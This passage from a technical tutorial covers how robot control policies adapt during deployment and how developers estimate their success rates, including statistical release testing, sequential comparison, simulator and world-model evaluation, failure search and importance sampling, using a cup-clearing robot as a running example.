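To prevent this, the developers would have to vary drag as well as load in training, so that the module could learn to tell a carpet from a crate. The robot would also have to do something that reveals the difference, such as letting its wheels roll freely for a moment, since the carpet would slow it down and the load would not. Adaptation therefore extends coverage mainly to conditions like those the policy learned to tell apart.

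### Learning from earlier attempts without changing the weights

Movement can reveal a load, but not which shelf the owner meant. For that, the robot needs to know whether its last attempt succeeded. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy across many tasks so that it improves quickly on a new one. Some methods learn starting weights that a few updates can adapt. Others keep the weights fixed and give the policy a memory, $C_t$, of earlier observations, actions and rewards, which carries over from one attempt to the next:

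$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, g, C_t)$$

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, added such a memory to the VLA π0.5. They recorded how a policy's attempts changed as reinforcement learning improved the policy, then trained the network to reproduce that progress from the history alone. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 48.6% to 66.2% on six tasks used in this training and from 53.3% to 60.6% on six others.

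In their most direct test on a real arm, the researchers told the policy to put a power adapter "into the plate" without specifying which of two plates, green or yellow, earned the reward. Success rose steadily after the first attempt, once the policy had received a reward signal. The epistemic POMDP calls for this behaviour, though the researchers had trained the policy on histories of this same two-plate puzzle.

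Results on an ordinary task were less clear. When the arm placed familiar fruit in a bowl or on a plate, it succeeded in 19 of 45 first attempts and 28 of 45 fourth attempts, compared with 21 of 45 for the original π0.5. The fourth attempts' advantage over the original could be chance. The method also needs a reward after each attempt, so the owner of a cup-clearing robot would have to tell it whether it had done the right thing.

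### Retrieving demonstrations and steering actions

A fixed policy can also receive help from outside. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain*, gave a policy access to a store of demonstrations, which may come from another robot or from videos of human hands. At each control step, the system finds the stored movement that best matches the current scene, and the policy adds a correction for its own body:

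$$a_{\text{robot}} = a_{\text{retrieved}} + \Delta a$$

Developers can add a task by adding demonstrations, without retraining. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the success rate at seven unfamiliar goal angles rose from 6.0% without retrieval to 34.9% with retrieval from a full store of demonstrations.

On five unfamiliar two-armed tasks in simulation, the retrieval policy succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, compared with 4.0% for the same kind of network without retrieval. Replaying the nearest demonstration succeeded in 26.0%, so most of the gain came from having a recording of the task. If an owner wants the robot to put the cups on a high shelf, somebody still has to demonstrate the task, but could do so by hand in a few minutes.

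Steering needs no new demonstrations. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, used a vision-language model to divide a task into stages and write a short program, $\mathcal{R}$, that scores proposed movements for each stage. For instance, it might score how close the gripper comes to the mug. As a flow-matching policy refines its action chunk, VLS shifts each refinement towards a higher score:

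$$\hat{v} = v + \lambda \nabla_a \mathcal{R}(a)$$

Here $v$ is the policy's own refinement and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. On LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects or changed tasks, a version of π0.5 improved from 23.7% to 36.8%. In a real-world test with a mug new to the policy, the score rose from zero to 40% over 20 trials. Grasping the right object earned half credit, so the score may overstate the share of completed tasks.

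The gains suggest that the policy already had some of the skills it needed but applied them in the wrong place. Most LIBERO-PRO attempts still fail with steering, and the extra computation slows the robot's reactions. The scoring program uses the positions of visible points, so it would steer the gripper to a half-full mug and an empty one in the same way.

### Updating the weights on the robot

Robots seldom receive rewards during use, so *test-time training* updates the network with the new images that they always receive. It does this through a *self-supervised* task, one whose answers come from the data themselves. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) mostly used inverse dynamics, in which the network is given two consecutive images and predicts the action that the robot took between them. The correct answer is available because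 the robot chose the action.

During training, the vision layers learn from both the reward and the self-supervised task. During use, the robot takes one training step on the self-supervised loss after each action, which changes the vision layers but not the layers that choose actions. If the vision layers can again recognise the effects of actions, they may also give the layers that choose actions useful information.

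The method improved results in 31 of 36 test environments. A real arm trained in simulation had to reach for a target or push a cube to it, with 25 runs per condition:

| Condition | Fixed weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, patterned tablecloth | 56% | 80% |
| Reaching, disco lights | 88% | 92% |
| Pushing, patterned tablecloth | 64% | 88% |
| Pushing, disco lights | 72% | 84% |

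In total, 70 of 100 runs succeeded with fixed weights and 86 of 100 with updates, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The tablecloth also increased friction, so the updates may have helped the controller adapt to more than the change in appearance.

An update can just as well make the policy worse. If $L$ is the self-supervised loss and $\eta$ the size of the step, the expected return after the update is roughly

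$$J(\theta - \eta \nabla L) \approx J(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla J \cdot \nabla L$$

The return rises only if the change that lowers the loss also happens to improve the task. A robot without rewards can't compute $\nabla J$, so it can't check. In a simulated maze, Hansen and colleagues compared inverse dynamics with a second self-supervised task, recognising how far an image has been rotated:

| Self-supervised task | New lighting: return before → with updates | New ceiling: return before → with updates |
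|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | 239 → −460 | 166 → −508 |
| Image rotation | −84 → 312 | 128 → 281 |

The inverse dynamics task had helped the arm, but in the maze it made the better policy lose hundreds of points. The researchers suggest that navigation depends more on understanding the scene than on fine motor control. Developers would have to choose the self-supervised task before they knew which home the robot would enter.

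A bad update also changes the robot's actions, which changes the data for the next update. *TTT-VLA* (2026) limits the damage by leaving the VLA itself unchanged and training only a *latent prompt*, a short list of numbers that the network receives alongside the image and instruction. Updating even this prompt during operation proved unstable, so the main method trains it on a batch of recordings collected beforehand. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead derives rewards from the environment during use, which at least ties the updates to task progress if the rewards measure it correctly.

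Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, found that updating one shared prompt for four simulated tasks lowered average success from 64.1% to 63.3%, while using a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1%. They then added a trial period, in which the robot continues with the old prompt while the system updates a copy. Both prompts are used to predict features of the next few images, and the new prompt replaces the old one only if its predictions are better.

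In one comparison, the policy succeeded in 67.5% of attempts without updates, 67.3% when the system accepted every proposed update, and 69.0% with the trial period. On a second simulated robot, the full procedure changed success by about one point or less and made one of four versions slightly worse. The trial period can reject updates that harm prediction, but a prompt that improves image prediction may still cause the robot to drop more cups.

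With central retraining, developers don't have to experiment on a robot in somebody's kitchen. They can collect recordings from many homes, have people label the outcomes, as was done for the 96-robot fleet, and discard a bad version before any owner receives it. But the owner with the thick carpet has to wait for the next release, and until then the robot will keep stopping short of the table.

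## Estimating the success rate before release

Before releasing the cup-clearing robot, its developers need to know how often it will clear a table in a home it has never entered. They can test only some homes, cups and requests, so their estimate has to account for chance in the trials and for the conditions they didn't test.

### A protocol for testing in unfamiliar homes

1. The developers write the success rule before the first trial. For example, every cup must stand upright and unbroken on the counter within ten minutes. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that the designer of the behaviour write the rule and that somebody else apply it, which makes gaps in the wording easier to spot.
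2. They set aside whole homes, with the cups and tables in them, and keep all data from those homes out of training. If they held back only a few episodes from every home, the policy would already have practised in each test kitchen.
3. They freeze the policy, its software and its camera settings. If the robot updates its weights during use, they freeze the update procedure and start every home from the same weights.
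4. A random draw from the operating conditions sets the cups, their positions and the request for each trial. People who have worked closely with a robot know which layouts suit it, and may choose them without meaning to.
5. The scorers do not know which policy is running. The hardware tests in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, ran every policy from one starting layout, in random order, before moving to the next. This also spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention evenly across the policies.
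6. A trial counts as a failure if a person touches the robot, moves a cup or takes over the controls.
7. The developers report every trial, including those that a hardware fault cut short, together with the home and the conditions.

Freezing the policy also means choosing which version to release before the test begins. Suppose five versions all have a true success rate of 90%, and each gets 100 trials in the test homes. The best of the five will score about 93.5% on average, purely by luck. To choose between versions by testing them, the developers need one set of homes for choosing and another for the final estimate.

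### What a count of failures can establish

If the robot fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A robot with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such 300-trial tests. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. At ten minutes per trial, including the reset, that is 500 hours of testing instead of 50.

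High scores from smaller tests are less certain than they seem. The best result in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 96-robot study, was one failure in 120 attempts. The two-sided 95% interval for that policy's true success rate runs from about 95.4% to almost 100%. A one-sided lower limit, like the one for 300 trials, would be about 96.1%.

For the cup-clearing robot, one trial should be one whole table. If the developers counted each of six cups separately, 300 tables would yield 1,800 results, but cups on the same table share the light, the tabletop and the place where the robot parked. Their results are not independent, so the formula would give a limit far too low.

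### Repeated trials in the same home

Tables in the same home have the same problem to a lesser degree. A home with a dark kitchen may cause failures all week, and another home may cause none. The *within-home correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike results from one home are. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. For a success rate $S$ from $n$ trials, with $m$ trials in each home, the 95% margin of error is roughly

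$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

The factor $1+(m-1)\rho$ is the *design effect*. Figure ran 420 trials of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. If the correlation within homes is 0.2, the design effect is 3.6, and the margin around the 56% success rate grows from about 5 points to about 9, as if Figure had run only 117 independent trials. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. It would mean success rates in individual homes have a standard deviation of about 22 points around 56%.

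More trials in the same homes help only a little. With the same correlation, the margin for 30 homes can't fall below about 8 points, no matter how many trials the robot runs in each. Spreading the same 420 trials over 105 homes, four in each, would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

A perfect score can also hide failures that occur only in some homes. Suppose the robot passes 300 trials, ten in each of 30 homes. Some other homes may have a feature that makes it fail every time, such as a glass table under a lamp. If 9.5% of all homes had such a feature, a random sample of 30 would include none of them 5% of the time. The test therefore rules out a failure rate above 1%, at 95% confidence, only if the home makes no difference to the result.

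### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

The 16-run plan for the operating conditions gives every tabletop equal weight. To estimate the success rate in use, the developers instead multiply the success rate in each condition, $S_k$, by that condition's share of use, $w_k$:

$$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k S_k$$

| Tabletop | Share of use | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 70% | 98% |
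| Patterned cloth | 15% | 96% |
| White laminate | 13% | 97% |
| Glass | 2% | 60% |

In this invented example, the plain average of the four success rates is 87.8%, and the weighted average is 96.8%. The weighted average is right for predicting how many tables the whole fleet will clear. It is a poor guide for the owner of a glass table, so the developers should report the four separate rates too.

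The shares of use are estimates too. If glass actually made up 10% of use, and wood correspondingly less, the weighted success rate would fall from 96.8% to 93.8%, and the failure rate would nearly double. Developers can estimate the shares by surveying customers' homes, provided the survey isn't limited to the people most eager to own a robot.

### The share of use that nobody tested

Weighting works only for conditions with test results. Suppose the tested conditions make up 95% of use and the robot fails in 1% of trials there. The other 5% of use involves conditions without any trials, such as tables that wobble. If $u$ is the unknown failure rate in those conditions, the overall failure rate is

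$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05\,u$$

The trials set no limit on $u$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The overall failure rate therefore lies between 0.95% and 5.95%.

More trials in the tested conditions would make the 1% estimate of the failure rate there more precise, but they cannot narrow this range, which is 5 points wide because 5% of use is untested. Improving the policy in the tested conditions would lower the range without narrowing it, since a policy that never failed there could still fail in up to 5% of use.

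A few trials in the untested conditions would narrow the range much more. If the developers drew 59 trials at random from those conditions and saw no failures, the 95% upper limit on $u$ would be about 5%, and the upper end of the overall range would drop from 5.95% to about 1.2%. They could also exclude wobbly tables from the operating conditions, though this helps only if the robot or its owner can recognise one. Or they could argue that a wobbly table is much like a tested one, but this replaces evidence with an assumption, which they should state alongside the result.

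In practice, nobody knows that the untested share is exactly 5%. Some of it consists of conditions the developers never thought of, so they cannot count them or sample trials from them. Testing the controller in randomly chosen homes, under whatever conditions are found there, brings some of these conditions into the sample.

### Comparing two policies without stopping on a lucky streak

Developers also need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Ordinary statistical tests are unreliable if developers run both policies, check the results periodically, and stop once the new one is clearly ahead. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm carries that risk at each check. With ten evenly spaced checks of two equally good policies, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%.

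Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, confirmed the problem in simulation with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates. They then developed a sequential test called STEP, which allows a look after every pair of trials:

1. The developers choose the largest number of trials per policy that they are willing to run, $N_{\max}$, and the total risk of a false alarm that they accept, $\alpha$.
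2. STEP divides the risk evenly, so each pair of trials adds $\alpha / N_{\max}$ to what the test may use up.
3. For each possible number of trials, an optimisation program works out which combinations of successes for the two policies justify stopping. It includes as many combinations as it can without exceeding the risk allowed so far.
4. The developers run one trial of each policy, look up the combination of successes, and either stop or continue.

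All the calculations take place before the first trial, so the results cannot influence the rule. If there is no conclusion after $N_{\max}$ trials, the test ends undecided.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials per policy before STEP allowed a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
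| Putting a carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | No conclusion |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket, simulation | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulation | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The real trials used a 5% risk and the simulated ones 1%. The ranges reflect different choices of $N_{\max}$, which made little difference. Large gaps can be detected within a couple of dozen trials, but 100 trials of each policy did not resolve an 8-point gap. Many robotics papers report gaps of that size from 20 or 30 trials.

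Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the gap between the policies, because the trials end when one happens to be well ahead. Developers can use a sequential test to pick the better policy, but they should estimate its success rate from a separate set of trials, with the number fixed in advance. Scores for partial progress give more information per trial than a record of success or failure, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to them.

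The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so a tester who divides a 10% risk of error equally among them has less than 0.5% for each. Once the evidence is enough to rank one pair, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) moves that pair's share of the risk to the pairs not yet ranked. It also directs new trials towards the policies that need them. In a ranking of four policies, it needed about half as many real trials as equal division did.

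### Shared testing on real robots

One laboratory can't easily test in hundreds of settings. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), set up at seven universities, shares the work among people who own the same kind of robot arm. A central server assigns an evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator chooses a scene and a task, runs both policies from closely matched starting positions, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, and records which was better and why. The policies run on remote computers, so their developers don't have to hand over the networks.

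The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they ran the other five policies on the same task, which gave 4,284 episodes and a full ranking to check against. Rankings from the paired comparisons alone agreed with the full ranking better than rankings from a conventional test with a fixed set of 17 tasks and 44 episodes per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for good agreement.

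To turn preferences into a ranking, RoboArena starts from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability $\theta$, and fits these abilities to the recorded preferences:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than its opponent's should win 73% of their comparisons. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty, because an evaluator can't learn which policy is better from an impossible task.

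The Bradley-Terry model always produces a complete ranking, whether or not the data support one. Badithela and colleagues applied AnyRank to 5,106 RoboArena trials of the seven policies and could not separate the top five at 90% confidence. The version of Bradley-Terry behind the public leaderboard ranked all seven, but the order of the middle four was different when it used 2,450 trials instead of 5,106. The two studies are compatible because a ranking can agree well with the full results mainly by placing the weakest policies correctly. The top five had average progress scores between 40% and 46%, while the other two had 35% and 5%.

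RoboArena gives the developers of the cup-clearing robot good evidence about which general-purpose policy to start from, but not a success rate for their product. Evaluators choose their own tasks, which may not resemble what owners request. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that letting evaluators choose the scenes also makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Their tests used arms on movable tables rather than robots that drive.

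### Predicting real results in simulators and world models

Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones, so developers would like to use them instead. The usual check is to run several policies in both settings and calculate the correlation between their simulated and real success rates. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear relationship. The simulated and real rates can differ widely even when the correlation is high. If three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of simulated trials and 70%, 80% and 90% of real ones, the correlation is exactly 1, but the simulated rates are 30 to 50 percentage points too low.

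A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), shows how badly a simulator misorders policies. With $R_i$ for the real success rate of policy $i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{j \text{ misordered with } i} |R_i - R_j|$$

A policy contributes zero to the MMRV if the simulator ranks it correctly against all the others. If the simulator swaps two policies with real success rates of 90% and 80% and ranks a third correctly, the MMRV is about 0.07.

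*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulators from video scans of real places. A person films the scene for two to five minutes. Software reconstructs its appearance and solid surfaces, and a generative model turns photographs of objects into 3D copies. Each new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Before evaluation, the policies train briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, because small visual differences such as missing shadows otherwise degrade their performance. Without this training, the simulated results correlated too weakly with the real ones to rank the policies accurately.

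This extra training is a problem for a release test because the policy in the simulator is not quite the frozen policy that owners will receive. PolaRiS also uses standard values for friction and lets the user estimate each object's mass. It would be a reasonable way to check whether the cup-clearing robot copes with a particular kitchen's layout, but it would be poor at testing whether the robot spills a half-full mug.

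A *learned world model* replaces the physics simulator with a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements. The policy responds to the predicted images, and the network predicts what follows. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 as a world model in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a VLA on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The world model ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes.

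They then used an image editor to change the scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the model's predictions. For their strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that stray soft toys would reduce performance the least, a coloured cloth on the table would reduce it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce it the most. The videos also showed that many attempts with unfamiliar objects failed because the robot reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana when it was told to pick up a pink brush.

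The table gives the correlations from these studies and from two world models that Badithela and colleagues used in the AnyRank study.

| Source | What the correlation compares | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues, Veo | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 |
| Jain and colleagues, scanned scenes | Policies in each of six scenes | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
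| Jain and colleagues, scanned scenes | Policies' average scores and their RoboArena scores | 0.98 |
| Badithela and colleagues, world model | Six RoboArena policies in varied scenes | 0.05 |
| Badithela and colleagues, world model adapted to one setting | Policies folding a towel | 0.89 |

The high figures come from few data points. The Veo figure is based on four kinds of change, and Jain and colleagues compared four policies, some of them far apart in quality. The figure of 0.05 excludes the seventh RoboArena policy, which was much worse than the rest and would have been easy to rank. World models seem to predict well in settings close to their training data and much less reliably across varied scenes. Jain and colleagues found the same with Ctrl-World, an openly available world model. When the robot touched an object, Ctrl-World often predicted events that did not happen, and its MMRV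 was 0.22.

Standard benchmarks were no better at predicting real-world performance. Nearly all the policies that Jain and colleagues tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their real-world performance ranged from poor to strong.

Even the Veo model is unsuitable for estimating a success rate. Its predicted rates were lower than the real ones, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Its episodes lasted only eight seconds, whereas clearing a table takes minutes. People also had to score the videos. The developers could still use such a model to choose which versions and kinds of change to test in real trials.

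### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A biased simulator can contribute to an estimate of the real success rate if the developers measure its bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They choose some test conditions at random and run each both on the real robot and in simulation. They then run many more conditions in simulation only. With $Y_i$ for a real score, $f_i$ for the simulated score in the same condition, $n$ paired conditions and $N$ simulated ones, the simplest version of the estimate is

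$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

Suppose the cup-clearing robot succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated kitchens. The developers then run both real and simulated trials in 60 of the test kitchens, and the robot succeeds in 82% of the real trials and 72% of the simulated ones. The simulator underestimates the success rate by 10 points in these kitchens, so the developers add 10 points to the original 70% and get a corrected estimate of 80%.

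The correction removes the bias on average however poor the simulator is, but it saves real trials only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-f) = 2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only when $r$ exceeds 0.5, and the results fit that threshold. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the correlation was 0.72, and SureSim saved more than 25% of the real trials. For a version of π0 that put objects in a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers removed the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

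These correlations compare one policy's results across conditions, which is a harder test than comparing the averages of several policies. A simulator can therefore rank policies almost perfectly and still not reduce the number of real trials developers need to estimate the success rate of the policy they intend to release. They can check whether it will by running a few dozen paired trials and calculating the two variances before running thousands of simulations.

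## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Random trials measure how often the cup-clearing robot fails, but they seldom uncover rare failures. If the robot drops a cup at one table in 25,000, a test at 300 random tables has about a 99% chance of missing the problem. Developers can instead search for conditions that make the robot fail, or try to prove that it can't fail anywhere in a range of conditions. A search can't rule out failures it didn't find, and a proof applies only to the developers' mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings.

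### Turning a requirement into a number

A search works best if it can distinguish a narrow success from a comfortable one. *Signal temporal logic*, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, makes this possible. Its main operators are "always" ($\square$) and "eventually" ($\lozenge$), each with a time window. For one carry to the counter, the developers might require that the cup never tilts by more than 20° and that it comes within 5 cm of its target inside 30 seconds:

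$$\varphi = \square_{[0,30]}\,(\text{tilt} \le 20^\circ) \;\wedge\; \lozenge_{[0,30]}\,(\text{distance} \le 5\text{ cm})$$

The *robustness* of an attempt, $\rho$, expresses the result as a single number. In the definition used by Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, robustness is negative if the attempt breaks the requirement and zero or more if it meets it, and its size is the margin. "Always" becomes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" becomes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of the two results. Degrees and centimetres are different units, so the developers divide each margin by its limit:

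$$\rho = \min\left(\min_t \frac{20 - \text{tilt}_t}{20},\;\; \max_t \frac{5 - \text{distance}_t}{5}\right)$$

| Attempt | Largest tilt | Closest distance to target | Tilt margin | Distance margin | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12° | 1 cm | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 19° | 1 cm | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 26° | 2 cm | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| D | 10° | 8 cm | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

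A pass-or-fail record would show the same result for A and B, although B came within 1° of failing. The scaling affects which attempt looks closest to failure, but not whether an attempt failed. Like a reward, robustness measures only what its formula includes.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for conditions $c$, such as the cup's position, its contents and the light, that make the robustness negative:

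$$\min_{c} \; \rho(c)$$

The search program simulates attempts under various conditions, computes the robustness of each, and uses the results to choose what to try next. Suppose the robustness falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the cup moves 10 cm towards the back of the table. The program then tries positions further back, even though every attempt so far has succeeded.

Simple methods can be enough for small problems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, found most of the failures of a simulated emergency-braking system by sampling starting states and visual conditions evenly. A kitchen has many more conditions to vary, so sampling them evenly would leave most combinations untried. Whatever the method, developers have to repeat each failure on the real robot, because the simulator may have caused it.

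### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures come from a series of small disturbances during the attempt and not from its starting conditions. Adaptive stress testing looks for these by training a second policy to disturb the first. At each step, the second policy chooses a disturbance $\delta_t$, such as an error in a sensor reading. It earns a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to find the most probable route to failure:

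$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\delta_t) \quad \text{subject to the attempt failing}$$

Suppose the robot drops a cup if its position errors over six steps add up to six standard deviations in one direction. One error of six standard deviations could cause the drop, and so could six errors of one standard deviation each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability density of the six small errors is $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) times that of the single large one. Adaptive stress testing would therefore report the small errors, which would each seem harmless in a test of one step at a time.

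Earlier researchers used the method on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and found sequences of image noise that led the aircraft off the runway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out that this search gave no guarantee and that noise doesn't represent changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

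### Estimating a rare failure by importance sampling

Once a search has found a failure, the developers need to know how often it will occur. Importance sampling simulates the dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If $p(c)$ is the probability of conditions $c$ in use and $q(c)$ their probability in the simulations, the estimated failure rate from $n$ attempts is

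$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)} \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ fails} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the search shows that the robot often drops clear glasses on glass tables in dim light, a combination that makes up 0.01% of use. The developers simulate 1,000 attempts and draw this combination half the time:

| Conditions | Share of use | Share of simulations | Weight | Failures | Contribution to the estimate |
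|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass, glass table, dim light | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 200 of 500 | 0.00004 |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The estimated probability of failure is 0.00004, or one in 25,000 attempts, with a standard error of about 6% of that value. Ordinary random sampling would need more than six million simulated attempts to be as precise.

The estimate is this precise only for the failure the developers already knew about. The 500 attempts under the other conditions produced no failures, but a single one would have added 0.002 to the estimate, 50 times its total value. Even with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate under those conditions is about 0.6%. Like the weighted success rate, the estimate also depends on the assumed share of use, here 0.01%.

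### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Searches in simulation need a simulator that produces realistic images, which can take months to build for a new place. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, instead edited photographs from the robot's own cameras and predicted how much each change would reduce success. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. People list the changes they want to test, such as blue light or a person beside the table.
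2. An image generator makes four edited versions of each photograph. A vision-language model picks the most accurate one, or discards all four.
3. RoboART measures how far each edited image is from the most similar training images. Like RADAR, it compares lists of numbers from inside a network, in this case the policy's own.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, RoboART flags the image as unfamiliar. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the policy's ordinary failure rate.
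5. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the share of edited images that RoboART flags.

For example, if the robot normally succeeds in 65% of attempts, the threshold flags 35% of ordinary images. If the threshold flags 90% of the images with a raised table, the predicted success rate with that table is 10%.

The researchers tested two policies that picked up objects with a real arm, an ordinary diffusion policy and a hybrid that combined diffusion with a motion planner. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with fixed lighting and a pink table surface, and both succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts. The researchers then ran at least 20 attempts per policy under each of 12 changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person nearby and a different table height.

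| Comparison with real results | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in success rate, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, real images of the changed scene | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error in success rate, real images of the changed scene | 20 points | 21 points |

The method correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would cope with a person nearby but do badly with a different table height. Changing the height by a few centimetres can cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%. This effect is hard to guess because the training objects had been in many positions on the table.

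Majumdar and colleagues consider the errors roughly as large as the noise in 20 real attempts. At a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would make the measured rate differ from the true one by about 9 points on average. Their comparison is fair for the hybrid policy, but the diffusion policy's 19-point error is about twice that large, so the predictions for that policy are better for ranking changes than for estimating success rates. Real images didn't give smaller errors than edited ones, although there were only about 20 real images per change.

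The researchers used the ranking to choose what to collect next. They recorded about 100 demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predicted performance: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. Further training on these demonstrations raised the hybrid policy's success rates under those changes two- to sevenfold. Success rates also rose two- to fivefold with other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no demonstrations. They compared the new policy only with the original, not with one trained on the same number of extra demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so the benefit of choosing by prediction remains unclear.

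RoboART examines only the first images of an attempt, and its edits to the lighting don't move the shadows. It also can't detect a change that doesn't show in the camera images, and Majumdar and colleagues give an object's mass as an example. For the cup-clearing robot, it could flag the glass table under a lamp but not the coffee in an opaque mug.

### Bounding the output of a small network

All these searches try one case at a time. A proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once, and the usual starting point is to calculate limits on what the network can output. Take a tiny controller with two inputs:

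$$u = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $x_1$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ anything from 0 to 0.5. *Interval bounds* follow the smallest and largest possible values through each operation:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | −0.5 | 2 |
| $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ | 0 | 2 |
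| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| $0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| $u$ | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The true range of $u$ is narrower, from −0.375 (at $x_1 = 0.25$, $x_2 = 0.5$) to 1.5 (at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$). To reach −0.75, the first ReLU would have to output 0, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.25 or less, while the second outputs 1.5, which requires $x_1$ to be 1. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they treat the two terms as unrelated.

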